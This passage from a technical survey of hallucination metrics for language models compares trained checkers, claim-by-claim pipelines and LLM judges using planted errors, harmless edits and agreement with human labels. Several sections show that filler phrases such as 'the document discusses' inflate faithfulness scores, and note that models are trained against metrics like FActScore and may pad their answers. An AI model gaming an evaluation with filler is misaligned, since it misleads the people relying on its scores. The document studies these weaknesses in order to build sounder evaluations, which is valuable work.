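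More detailed scales are harder to apply reliably. Ordering answers by severity requires more than two labels, but Yan and colleagues found that judges were inconsistent when they graded the degree of hallucination. HQH avoids this problem by having the judge give a simple verdict on the main answer and count any further false claims. A count is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but a wrong dose and a wrong street name still count the same.

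Weighting claims by importance conflicts with measuring a rate. If one leaflet has one dangerous error among ten claims and another has three trivial errors among ten, their hallucination rates are 10% and 30%, but a metric that weights errors by severity should rank the first leaflet as worse. Giving central content more weight can also hide a serious error in a side remark, such as a false emergency number at the end of a letter. It seems best to report the unweighted rate and a severity score separately.

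These properties can also conflict in other ways. Core penalizes text that contains little information, but a user who wants to avoid false statements may prefer a short, safe answer. Ignoring its own knowledge helps a judge measure faithfulness but can make it worse at measuring factuality.

### Which properties matter for which use

A metric used to filter single answers needs a high hit rate and a tolerable false alarm rate on the user's own kind of text. It also needs to be stable across repeated runs, since otherwise the same answer may pass one day and fail the next. Ranking answers by severity is less important if the filter blocks every hallucinated answer, but it is essential if people review only the worst ones.

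When a metric is used to compare systems, its most important property is that its bias is the same for all of them. A metric that penalizes paraphrase, for example, is biased against systems that paraphrase more, even though this difference in style is harmless.

Anyone who wants to publish an absolute hallucination rate needs a metric with a small bias, or at least a known one. Steady error rates matter most in this case, because a user can correct for a known error but not for one that changes with each dataset.

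If a metric is used to train models or rank them on a public leaderboard, it is essential that filler and obvious claims do not raise the score. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers already train models to score well on FActScore. Deliberate padding is less of a concern in a private test of a model not trained against the metric, though some models may pad their answers anyway.

For every use, a metric needs to agree with human labels on ordinary output. It also needs sensitivity, because no other property makes up for failing to detect errors. Generality is a lower priority if the metric will be used on only one kind of text. In the table below, only reliability has a pass mark, the conventional 0.9 that Xiao and colleagues cite.

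| Property | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Score a random text and a sound reference | A damaged text scores above the reference |
| Sensitivity | Plant more and more errors | The score stays flat or improves |
| Robustness | Plant each type of error separately | The score barely moves for one type |
| Generality | Repeat the tests on other tasks and subjects | Results drop sharply on some of them |
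| Human correlation | Compare with labels on ordinary model output | Weak correlation, even if planted errors gave a strong one |
| Stability under harmless edits | Reword a text without changing its meaning | The score moves as much as after a real correction |
| Resistance to filler | Add empty phrases, obvious facts or repetitions | The score improves |
| Weight for central content | Put the same kind of error in a main point and in a side remark | Both cost the same |
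| Ordering by severity | Score versions with a known order of severity | A worse version gets a better score |
| Reliance on the source | Use sources that contradict common knowledge | True but unsupported claims pass |
| Steady error rates | Measure hit and false alarm rates on several datasets | The rates vary widely |
| Small system-level bias | Compare estimated and human-labelled rates for each system | The metric favours some systems |
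| Reliability on repeated runs | Score the same outputs twice | The correlation is below 0.9 |
| Convergent validity | Compare with a different method for the same kind of hallucination | Weak correlation |
| Discriminant validity | Compare with fluency, length and hedging | They explain the scores as well as hallucination does |

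## Testing a metric with planted errors and harmless edits

Many of the properties in the last table describe how a score should respond to an edit, so a user can test them by editing answers. The score should fall when an edit adds a real error and stay the same when an edit changes only the wording. Either test is easy to pass alone, because a score that doesn't respond to edits passes the wording test and a score that falls after any edit passes the error test.

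### Planting errors step by step

Gharsallah and colleagues presented their method for planting errors at a workshop in Marseille in June 2025. The extended version of September 2026 reports the same experiments. The method starts from a question with a correct answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the answer. This version, A0, should contain no errors.
2. A grammar parser marks the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and the objects of verbs. It skips grammatical subjects, because replacing the subject can change what the whole answer is about.
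3. The program drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question, which keeps the altered answer on topic.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top share, for example 80%.
5. The program deals these phrases into four groups, so that each group gets some important phrases and some minor ones.
6. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but wrong phrases, which gives A1. It then alters the second group in A1 to produce A2, and continues in this way to A4.

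One question is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The correct answer describes Independence Day and says the colonies were no longer under British rule.

| Version | Main new errors | Former ruler, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | Britain |
| A1 | The Declaration's date moves from July 4 to August 5 | Britain |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781, and "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" | Britain |
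| A3 | The federal holiday becomes an unofficial event, the adoption becomes a proposal, and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2 | Britain |
| A4 | The country becomes the "United States of the Colonies", and British rule becomes Spanish rule | Spain |

The edits also change how coherent the text is. A1 dates the Declaration to August 5 but still says that Congress voted "two days earlier, on July 2", so a judge could spot the contradiction without knowing either date. A3 moves the vote to August 2, which makes the text less accurate but more coherent.

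Gharsallah and colleagues applied the method to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia, producing 500 answers. To check the planted errors, they had a human expert write versions A0 to A4 for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the expert's and the program's versions of each level without knowing which was which. They could choose the one that better matched the intended level, accept both or reject both.

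Leaving out A0, neither evaluator had a preference on 34 of the 80 pairs. On 27 pairs, one or both evaluators preferred the program's version and neither preferred the expert's. The reverse was true on 17, and on 2 the evaluators preferred opposite versions. (These counts come from the paper's table of choices. The paper reports 82.5% ties, which must include many pairs on which one evaluator had a preference.) The program's errors therefore seem about as suitable as the expert's.

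The evaluators made the same choice on 41 of the 80 pairs (51%), when chance alone would give 45%, so kappa was only 0.113. Agreement could be this low because the two versions were equally good, which would make any preference close to arbitrary, or because the evaluators couldn't tell how wrong an A2 answer ought to be. The check therefore gives the severity levels only weak support.

### What the severity scores reward

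The next table shows how closely the scores followed the levels from A0 to A4, with −1 as the ideal.

| Method | Language model | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Pipeline with an entailment classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Pipeline with an entailment classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Judge, joint best r of six | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
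| Judge, weakest of six | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

None of the six judges used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap between RAGAS and the judges may reflect the model as well as the method. The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B make a fairer comparison, and the pipeline still does better, at −0.83 against −0.74 for the judge. But as a judge, Llama compares the whole answer with the reference and gives a whole number from 1 to 5, while in the pipeline it only splits the text into claims, which a separate entailment classifier checks. The comparison therefore favours the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the splitting, the classifier or the finer scale made the difference.

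The definition of severity also favors the claim-by-claim pipelines, because the severity levels in effect count altered facts, as these pipelines do. If each of the four steps alters another fifth of the facts, a pipeline that counts without error scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a correlation of exactly −1 with severity. RAGAS came close, with scores that fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2.

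Suppose a judge gives most weight to whether the answer names the right former ruler. It might reasonably score the five Independence Day texts 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Its correlation with the levels would be −0.83, and its τ would be −0.7 because three of the ten pairs are ties. By this test the judge is a worse metric than the counter, though many readers would prefer the judge's scores.

The levels also mean different things for different questions. A4 still names the vice president for "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", while A1 already names the wrong person for a question about who wrote the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair". The experiment is good evidence that pipelines count errors well, but much weaker evidence that they measure how badly an answer would mislead someone. The judges were also small or mid-sized open models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current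 ones.

### Pairs that differ by one error

A simpler design compares a sound text with a copy that contains a single error. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, had crowd workers write 889 such copies of news summaries. The researchers specified one of seven types of error for 693 of them and let the workers choose freely for the rest. In one copy, football clubs want more "foreign" players instead of more "homegrown" ones.

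Ma and colleagues scored metrics by consistency and AUROC. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the false copy scores lower than the original. AUROC ignores the pairing and measures how well the metric separates all the false copies from all the originals. The table shows four of the 12 metrics on the 693 requested errors. BARTScore is the probability that a summarization model assigns to the summary, and QAFactEval is a question-answering metric.

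| Metric | Consistency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-2 (precision) | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 0.64 |

BARTScore ranks first on consistency but only fifth on AUROC. It nearly always gives a summary a lower score after an error is planted in it, but its scores vary so much between articles that no single cut-off works well. Q² ranks second to last on consistency but second on AUROC. It may often give the original and altered summaries the same score because none of its questions concerns the altered word, and a tie counts as a failure. Consistency is therefore the more relevant measure for comparing two drafts of the same summary, and AUROC for filtering summaries with a cut-off.

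BARTScore also shows why planted errors need a control. Replacing a word with a less expected one lowers a text's probability, and therefore its BARTScore, even when the text remains true. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o replace common words with synonyms in summaries of legal judgments, and the average BARTScore fell from 0.16 to 0.07. Some of the metric's success on planted errors may therefore be a reaction to unusual wording.

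Another way to use pairs is to count a success only if the metric passes the sound text and rejects the false one. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, did this with 2,000 pairs of statements about videos. A metric that gives the same verdict every time scores 0% under this rule, so it can't earn the kind of inflated score that a constant label got on the Begin dialogues. Coin-flipping scores 25%. The best of four dedicated detectors scored 34.63%, and Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, scored 83.63%.

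### Edits that should change nothing

Planted errors can't show whether a metric reacts to the error or to the editing. Ramprasad and Wallace approached this from three directions.

They first tested whether the metrics relied on surface clues. They sorted summaries into easy and hard ones with a classifier that used only features such as shared word pairs, the share of names that also appear in the source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary is. QuestEval and SummaC lost the most accuracy between easy and hard cases, while UniEval, MiniCheck and the GPT-4o-mini judge lost less. Even a good metric should lose some accuracy, because new words and names missing from the source are real but weak evidence of an error. How much a metric loses compared with others is therefore more informative than whether it loses any.

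The second experiment compared small corrections that people had made to summaries with errors against harmless edits to the same summaries. A GPT-4 model made the harmless edits by rewriting the uncorrected summaries in eight ways that should not change the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, shuffling the sentences and replacing words with synonyms. The judge was the only metric whose scores consistently rose after the corrections and mostly stayed the same after the harmless edits.

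One of the eight edits added an irrelevant but accurate sentence from the source. Most metrics raised their scores at least as much for this as for a real correction. A small rise is defensible if a metric reports the share of supported sentences. On such a metric, a four-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 75%. Adding an accurate fifth sentence raises the score to 80%, but correcting the false one raises it to 100%, so the two gains shouldn't be similar.

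The third experiment used phrases with no content. "The document discusses", used as the whole summary, scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. So did a sentence declaring that the summary agrees with the document. Appending either one to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. For most of these metrics, this was often a larger gain than replacing a small summarization model with a much better one.

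The published examples suggest that filler can raise a score because some metrics average over sentences. MiniCheck gave an unsupported claim about water 0.005, the filler phrase alone 0.98, and the two together 0.49, which is their average. UniEval's scores fit the same pattern, with 0.48 for the claim, 0.99 for the phrase and 0.74 for both. In such cases, using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would remove the benefit of filler. It wouldn't fully solve the problem for AlignScore, which gave the two together 0.76, well above the 0.63 average of their separate scores (0.33 and 0.93). Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples to be striking, so the average gains are a better guide to the size of the problem.

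Nobody submits "the document discusses" as a summary, so a developer could fairly object that the score for the phrase alone doesn't matter. The 0.1 to 0.15 for appended phrases is more relevant, because real summaries already contain this wording and a system that uses it often may gain from it. Ramprasad and Wallace found the phrase by searching the top-scoring fifth of real summaries for characteristic word pairs, which included "the document" and "document discusses". This is a stronger reply to the objection than the one they give, which is that developers offer these metrics for any document and any summary. The objection doesn't apply to paraphrases, since paraphrasing is a normal part of writing a summary.

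Mujahid and colleagues repeated the test of harmless edits on summaries of long stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. The effect of a paraphrase depended on the metric and the subject. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average fell from 0.52 to 0.38, while MiniCheck's barely changed (0.84 to 0.85). On the scientific summaries, AlignScore's average fell only from 0.21 to 0.20.

Averages like these can hide instability. If a paraphrase raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average change is zero. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute change over N summaries:

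Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ |score of edited textᵢ − score of original textᵢ|

In this example Δ is 0.2. Both figures are useful because the signed average shows a bias for or against a style, and Δ shows how far individual scores move.

### A small test suite

A useful suite needs about 100 sound answers and 50 hallucinated ones from the system that the metric will score, all checked by people. The hallucinated answers are needed to test whether adding filler raises the score, because a sound answer may already have the top score. The tests below apply to a faithfulness metric. For a factuality metric, the added detail in the sixth row must be false as well as unsupported.

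| Start from | Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | None; score it a second time | Same score |
| Sound answer | Paraphrase it | Same score |
| Sound answer | Change the order of sentences or the layout | Same score |
| Sound answer | Change one name, number or date | Lower score |
| Sound answer | Reverse one relation, such as "rose" to "fell" | Lower score |
| Sound answer | Add one plausible detail that the source lacks | Lower score |
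| Sound answer | Remove a condition or a "may" | Lower score |
| Sound answer | Plant one dangerous error in one copy and three trivial ones in another | Lower score for the dangerous error, if severity matters |
| Hallucinated answer | Append an empty phrase | No higher score |
| Hallucinated answer | Correct the error | Higher score |

Scoring the unedited answers twice gives a baseline for the other rows. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that runs this kind of test on language-model judges, including the repeated baseline. In one demonstration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded conversations from 1 to 10. Its grades changed by more than one point on 4.0% of the unedited items when it scored them again, and on 15.9% when the tool reordered the grading criteria in the prompt. The suite should therefore test edits to the judge's prompt as well as to the answers.

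A metric that gives repeatable results still needs to be checked against the other rows. When judging which of two answers was better, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on at most 0.4% of repeated items but on 14% to 16% of harmlessly edited ones.

For each row, the user should record how often the score moves in the expected direction and how often the verdict changes at the cut-off in use. The user should also record the share of answers whose score falls further after a planted error than after a paraphrase. This share will be about 50% if the metric can't distinguish the two. With 100 answers, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between metrics may be due to chance.

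Results should be reported separately for each type of error. Ma and colleagues found that nearly every metric did worse on errors built from the article's own words than on errors that brought in new ones. An average over types would hide such a weakness and would depend on how many errors of each type the user happened to plant.

### Checking the edits

A language model can write the edits, but people need to check them, because the model may change the meaning even when told to preserve it. Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite summaries with "logically equivalent negations", but one of their published examples turns the statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into the statement that they do not. An entailment classifier labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original, compared with 5% or less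 for every other kind of edit. On the legal summaries, UniEval's average fell from 0.82 to 0.39 and MiniCheck's from 0.84 to 0.40. The paper presents these drops as failures to handle negation, but some of the decline may reflect the changes in meaning.

Mujahid and colleagues argue that the classifier may misread sentences in isolation, and that a high rate shows only that the model did add negations. The classifier may have misread some sentences, but the example does reverse the meaning. If many others do too, UniEval and MiniCheck correctly lowered their scores, and the metrics whose scores stayed steady missed real errors. UniEval and MiniCheck also gave negated summaries lower scores in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment, where the published example does keep the meaning, so their weakness on harmless negations may be real. The long-document figures can't show how large it is.

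Padding can also look harmless but change a claim. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The edits meant to be harmless included padding such as "as is well known", which adds an assertion that isn't in the evidence. In the first batch, a majority of annotators thought the padding had changed the claim in 67.4% of 46 cases. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

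Three people checked all 478 edits in the main study. They confirmed 246 of the 288 that were supposed to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 that were supposed to be harmless. Most of the edits lost were of two kinds that made the sentence longer. The researchers dropped both kinds because the annotators disagreed about them too often. Without the check, about half of the "harmless" edits would have been unfit for the test. People also make mistakes when they write the errors themselves. In *BUMP*, 16% of the requested errors turned out to be of a different type, and the researchers relabelled them.

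A workable procedure has four parts:

- Use different models to write the edits, to screen them and to serve as the metric. A model may overlook the same errors in all three roles.
- Screen paraphrases with an entailment classifier in both directions. If the original supports the paraphrase but not the reverse, the paraphrase has probably lost something.
- Show people the two texts in random order, without saying which is the original or what the edit was for, and ask whether the facts differ. Discard the pairs on which they disagree.
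- Keep the failures that are still useful. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, checked every planted error by hand and moved those that deserved no penalty to their set of harmless edits.

A metric's detection rate depends on which model writes the errors. Hassell and colleagues had two models make the same list of edits to solved maths problems. As the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49% of the solutions damaged by one model and 68% of those damaged by the other. Across all the judges and tasks, switching the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average, but changed the rate of reactions to harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Two metrics' detection rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same set of errors.

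### When a metric passes only one test

More often, recent judges seem to ignore both harmless edits and many real changes. Seven judges tested by Chen and colleagues kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. On the maths problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reacted to fewer than 1% of harmless edits and was right about at least 98% of the original solutions, yet it missed a third to a half of the damaged ones. Some of that damage may have been too mild to deserve a different verdict, but high accuracy on ordinary items doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

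With such a metric, the cut-off is the first thing to check. A judge that lowers its score from 5 to 4 after an error has responded to it, even if the user's rule passes both scores. Chen and colleagues asked judges for graded scores and, before comparing detection rates, chose cut-offs at which every judge stayed steady on at least 90% of harmless edits. Comparing metrics at their default cut-offs may only show that one is stricter. If no cut-off helps, the results by type of error show which errors the metric can still detect. The seven judges reacted to 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new field, but to only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". A pass from such a metric is poor evidence that an answer is sound, but its flags may still be worth reading.

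A metric that catches planted errors but also reacts to paraphrases makes a poor filter because it will reject good answers for their wording. It may still be useful for comparing systems if its scores rise for some paraphrases and fall for others, giving a large Δ but a signed average near zero, because these changes largely cancel over many answers. A signed average well away from zero, such as AlignScore's −0.14 on paraphrased legal summaries, is a bias that would distort the comparison.

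Averaging a metric's results on the two tests would hide how it fails. A metric that never reacts, one that always reacts, and one that gets half of each test right would all average 50%. A metric that passes both tests is ready to be compared with human labels on ordinary output. It can still fail that comparison, as FEQA did in *GO FIGURE* after responding correctly to planted errors.

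## Choosing between trained checkers, claim-by-claim pipelines and language-model judges

Three of the studies above found a language-model judge to be the most reliable metric they tested, and one found claim-by-claim pipelines better. A judge had the best average score in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison, and in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, harmless edits and filler changed a judge's scores the least. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a kappa with human labels of 0.72 for a judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. Gharsallah and colleagues, however, conclude that pipelines "significantly outperform" judges in detecting factual errors. These findings may not conflict, because the studies used different tests.

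### Why the studies disagree

The three studies that favour judges used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it did better overall than word overlap, entailment classifiers, question-answering metrics and trained checkers. None of these studies tested a modern claim-by-claim pipeline. Gharsallah and colleagues tested only judges and pipelines, and their judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

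Most answers in *The Illusion of Progress* contain essentially one fact, so there is little to split into claims, and the metric only has to classify each answer as right or wrong. Gharsallah and colleagues chose reference answers of 250 to 700 characters, and their severity levels favour metrics that count errors.

Two other studies compared the approaches more directly. Tamber and colleagues had the same models judge summaries both whole and claim by claim, on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Llama 3.3-70B split the summaries into claims. The table shows average balanced accuracy, using the better of two prompts for whole summaries.

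| Model | Kind | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | Judge | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Judge | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Judge | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | Trained checker | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355M) | Trained checker | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| AlignScore-large (355M) | Trained checker | 65.2% | 58.3% |

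Splitting summaries into claims helped most of the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones, probably because short statements are easier for a small model to check, while a strong model loses useful context. The prompts for claims and whole summaries also differed, so the difference in results isn't due to splitting alone. The best trained checker came within four points of GPT-4o, a good result for a model that a company can run on its own hardware.

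Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, kept the model and inputs the same and changed what the judge had to do before giving a verdict. The judge either assessed the answer as a whole, split the answer into claims and looked for each in the reference, or split the reference into claims and looked for each in the answer. Half of the answers were exact copies of the reference. The other half were common misconceptions on TruthfulQA and true but incomplete answers on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers. The table shows accuracy.

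| Judge | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, answer split | ASQA, whole answer | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 81.0% | 71.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% | 96.3% | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer into claims was slightly better for detecting falsehoods but much worse for omissions, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what is missing. Only the TruthfulQA columns concern hallucination, and there the advantage of splitting was significant for two of the four judges, Sonnet and Gemini. Every claim in the incomplete ASQA answers may be true, so the ASQA results don't show that splitting is a mistake for detecting hallucination.

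A strong judge that reads the whole text is at least competitive with a pipeline for a yes-or-no verdict. A pipeline is better when the user needs to know how many claims are wrong, or which ones.

### How well recent judges agree with people

Most studies critical of language-model judges, including Godbole and Jia's, used GPT-4-class models or smaller ones. Several studies from 2026 checked their judges against people, though not every judge was a new model.

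Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, had GPT-4o compare English and Arabic answers with reference answers. One annotator then labelled 180 of the GPT-4o-judged answers without seeing the judge's labels. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to judge medical answers and the reasoning behind them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested a judge on programming answers that might refer to nonexistent software. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had judges grade how faithful a text was to its input data. The figures below from that paper are for Claude Opus 5 on 108 items not used to tune the prompt.

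| Study | What the judge assessed | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusing the Impossible* | Outcome of a programming answer | 94% | 0.91 |
| Yang and colleagues | Final medical answer | 94.0% | 0.87 |
| Yang and colleagues | Hallucination in a step of reasoning | 89.7% to 91.7% | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Answer compared with a reference | 91.1% | 0.82 |
| *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* | Grade for faithfulness | 70.4% | 0.76 (weighted) |

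Most items with high agreement were fairly easy, because the judge had a reference to compare with. Alansari and colleagues also chose equal numbers of answers that the judge had flagged and answers that it had passed, which fixes chance agreement at 50%. If the judge and the annotator had each flagged 80% of the answers, the same 91.1% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.72.

The 0.91 is somewhat inflated. The researchers labelled 138 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every answer where they disagreed with the judge. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it.

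The often-quoted 94.0% from Yang and colleagues concerns the correctness of final answers, not hallucination. On hallucination, their judge agreed with each annotator nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other, with kappas lower by 0.02 to 0.04. But the judge and the annotators relied on the same reference reasoning, which was written by a model from the judge's own family.

Grading faithfulness was harder. Claude Opus 5 matched people's grades 70.4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.4%. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the 0.76 can't be compared directly with the other values. These results and the kappa of 0.46 on agent records in *Beyond Final Answers* suggest that agreement with people depends at least as much on the task as on how new the judge is. All of these results compare judges only with people, so they don't show that judges beat trained checkers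 or pipelines on the same items.

### Weaknesses of judges

A judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace tested the judge on altered documents from the ConflictBank dataset, it preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents.

These rates are low, but comparing two summaries is a lenient test. A judge that scores the supported summary 90 and the unsupported one 70 ranks them correctly, yet a cut-off of 60 would pass both. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries shrank sharply with the altered documents, so the problem may be larger at a fixed cut-off. Ramprasad and Wallace ran this test only on the judge, but trained checkers also start from pretrained language models, so they may have the same problem.

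Changing the prompt can turn a strict judge into a lenient one. Valjakka and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B judge 300 answers by Mistral-7B. With a prompt about faithfulness, it raised 89 false alarms and missed 28 hallucinations, which overstated the hallucination rate by 20 points. With a prompt about factual correctness, it raised 34 false alarms and missed 52 hallucinations, which understated the rate by 6 points. Larger models can also respond differently from one another to the same prompt. When asked about faithfulness, Claude Opus 4.7 gave verdicts much like those of judges asked about correctness, but GPT-5.4 did not.

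Judges may favour their own output, though the evidence is mixed. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B was more lenient towards its own answers than towards Gemma-2-9B's under all three prompts. With the correctness prompt, it understated its own hallucination rate by 24 points and Gemma's by 16. Part of this gap may exist because Llama hallucinated more often, so there were more errors to miss.

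Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses to 511 tasks. The table shows the hallucination rate that each judge reported.

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini-high | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| o3-mini-high | 10.2% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.9% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

No judge ranked itself first, and all three ranked Llama 4 Maverick last. But Llama put itself only 3 points behind o3-mini-high, while the other judges put the gap at about 8. The larger problem is that the judges disagreed on absolute rates, putting o3-mini-high's hallucination rate at 6%, 13% and 18% of responses.

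Replacing one version of a judge with another can also change the results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared judges on 60 dialogues that people had labelled for lies rather than hallucinations. GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.815, while the newer and smaller GPT-5.4-mini had 0.720 and was less consistent when it graded the same items again. Checks this small are noisy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.638 on one set of 30 dialogues and 1.000 on the other.

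Cost often decides which judge a team can use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people, but used Kimi K3 because Opus 5 was too expensive to run on the full data. Trained checkers are far cheaper. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a finding that MiniCheck matches GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

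### Guiding a judge with labelled examples

Labelled examples can make a judge more accurate, as FaithJudge shows. Tamber and colleagues tested it on FaithBench as follows:

1. People label ten models' summaries of an article and link each suspect passage to the relevant part of the article.
2. The prompt contains the article and nine of the summaries with their labels.
3. The judge decides whether the tenth summary is hallucinated.
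4. The researchers compare the verdict with the human label, and repeat the process for every summary.

Examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy as a judge from 68.8% to 84.0%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1-8B did not improve. These figures exclude questionable and benign cases. On three sets of responses from RAGTruth, the examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy by 4 to 10 points.

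FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It therefore tends to understate the hallucination rate on this data.

FaithJudge also ranked models more like people did. It reversed 6 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models relative to the human ranking, while Vectara's older leaderboard reversed 16. Part of this advantage comes from FaithJudge using the same articles as the annotators, while the older leaderboard used a much larger set.

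The main limitation is that every source needs its own labelled responses. This is practical for a benchmark that reuses a fixed set of articles, but not for a chatbot that receives new documents every day. The examples may also help most with errors that several models make about the same article, and less when a new model makes a new kind of mistake.

### Where pipelines go wrong

A pipeline can introduce errors when it splits a text into claims. "She says the drug cured her, but her doctors disagree" may become "The drug cured her", which the author never claimed. A claim may also contain a pronoun, and nobody can check "It closed in 2019" without knowing what closed. A pipeline can rewrite this as "The Leeds factory closed in 2019", but the claim then includes the factory's location, and a mistake about the city may count more than once. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025)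 addresses this by checking each claim alongside its context.

A pipeline that searches for evidence may also fail to find it. *FaStFact* (2025) reports that earlier pipelines gathered too little evidence, and collects whole web pages instead. It compared five pipelines using F1@K′, a score that combines the accuracy of a text's claims with their number. The score based on human labels was 0.792.

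| Pipeline | Score | Difference from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | +0.127 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 |

All four older pipelines scored the texts too high. Missing evidence would normally make a score too low, so these overestimates probably have another cause, such as lenient checking or too many easy claims. FaStfact saves money by skipping the search when its language model is confident about a claim, which makes it vulnerable to the same problem as a judge that relies on its own knowledge.

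A pipeline also needs a rule for claims it can't settle. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives them a separate "undecidable" label. Without such a label, a failed search can look like a hallucination. The paper reports that its pipeline correlates better with human evaluations than existing methods.

A claim-by-claim pipeline can miss a false paragraph made of true claims, even if it splits and checks them perfectly. Suppose a biography combines the career of one Maria Silva, a chemist, with the prizes of another, a novelist. Each claim is true of one of them, so a pipeline that accepts support from any document may pass every claim. Splitting can also lose the order of events. "The regulator warned savers. The bank then collapsed" is false if the warning came after the collapse, even though both events happened. A judge that reads the whole paragraph can catch such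 errors, so one whole-text check is worth adding to a pipeline.

### Combining several metrics

Combining metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. If three metrics are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all fail on the same items, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Kulkarni and colleagues built their ensemble of five metrics using factor analysis of mixed data. This method puts numeric scores and yes-or-no labels on a common scale, then looks for the weighted sum that varies most across the answers:

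F = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, with the weights chosen to maximize Var(F) while Σⱼ wⱼ² = 1

Here zⱼ is a rescaled score or label and wⱼ is its weight. The weights are computed without human labels. The method finds what the metrics have in common, which may be hallucination but could also be answer length or copied wording. The sign of F is also arbitrary, because F and −F have the same variance, so the user has to decide which end means "hallucinated".

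The ensemble did well on Begin WoW and HaluEval's questions. Kulkarni and colleagues note that it worked best where the numeric metrics and the yes-or-no metrics differed most in quality, and suggest that the two groups capture different aspects of hallucination. But the ensemble's gain over its best member was small, never more than 0.02 on any of the five datasets.

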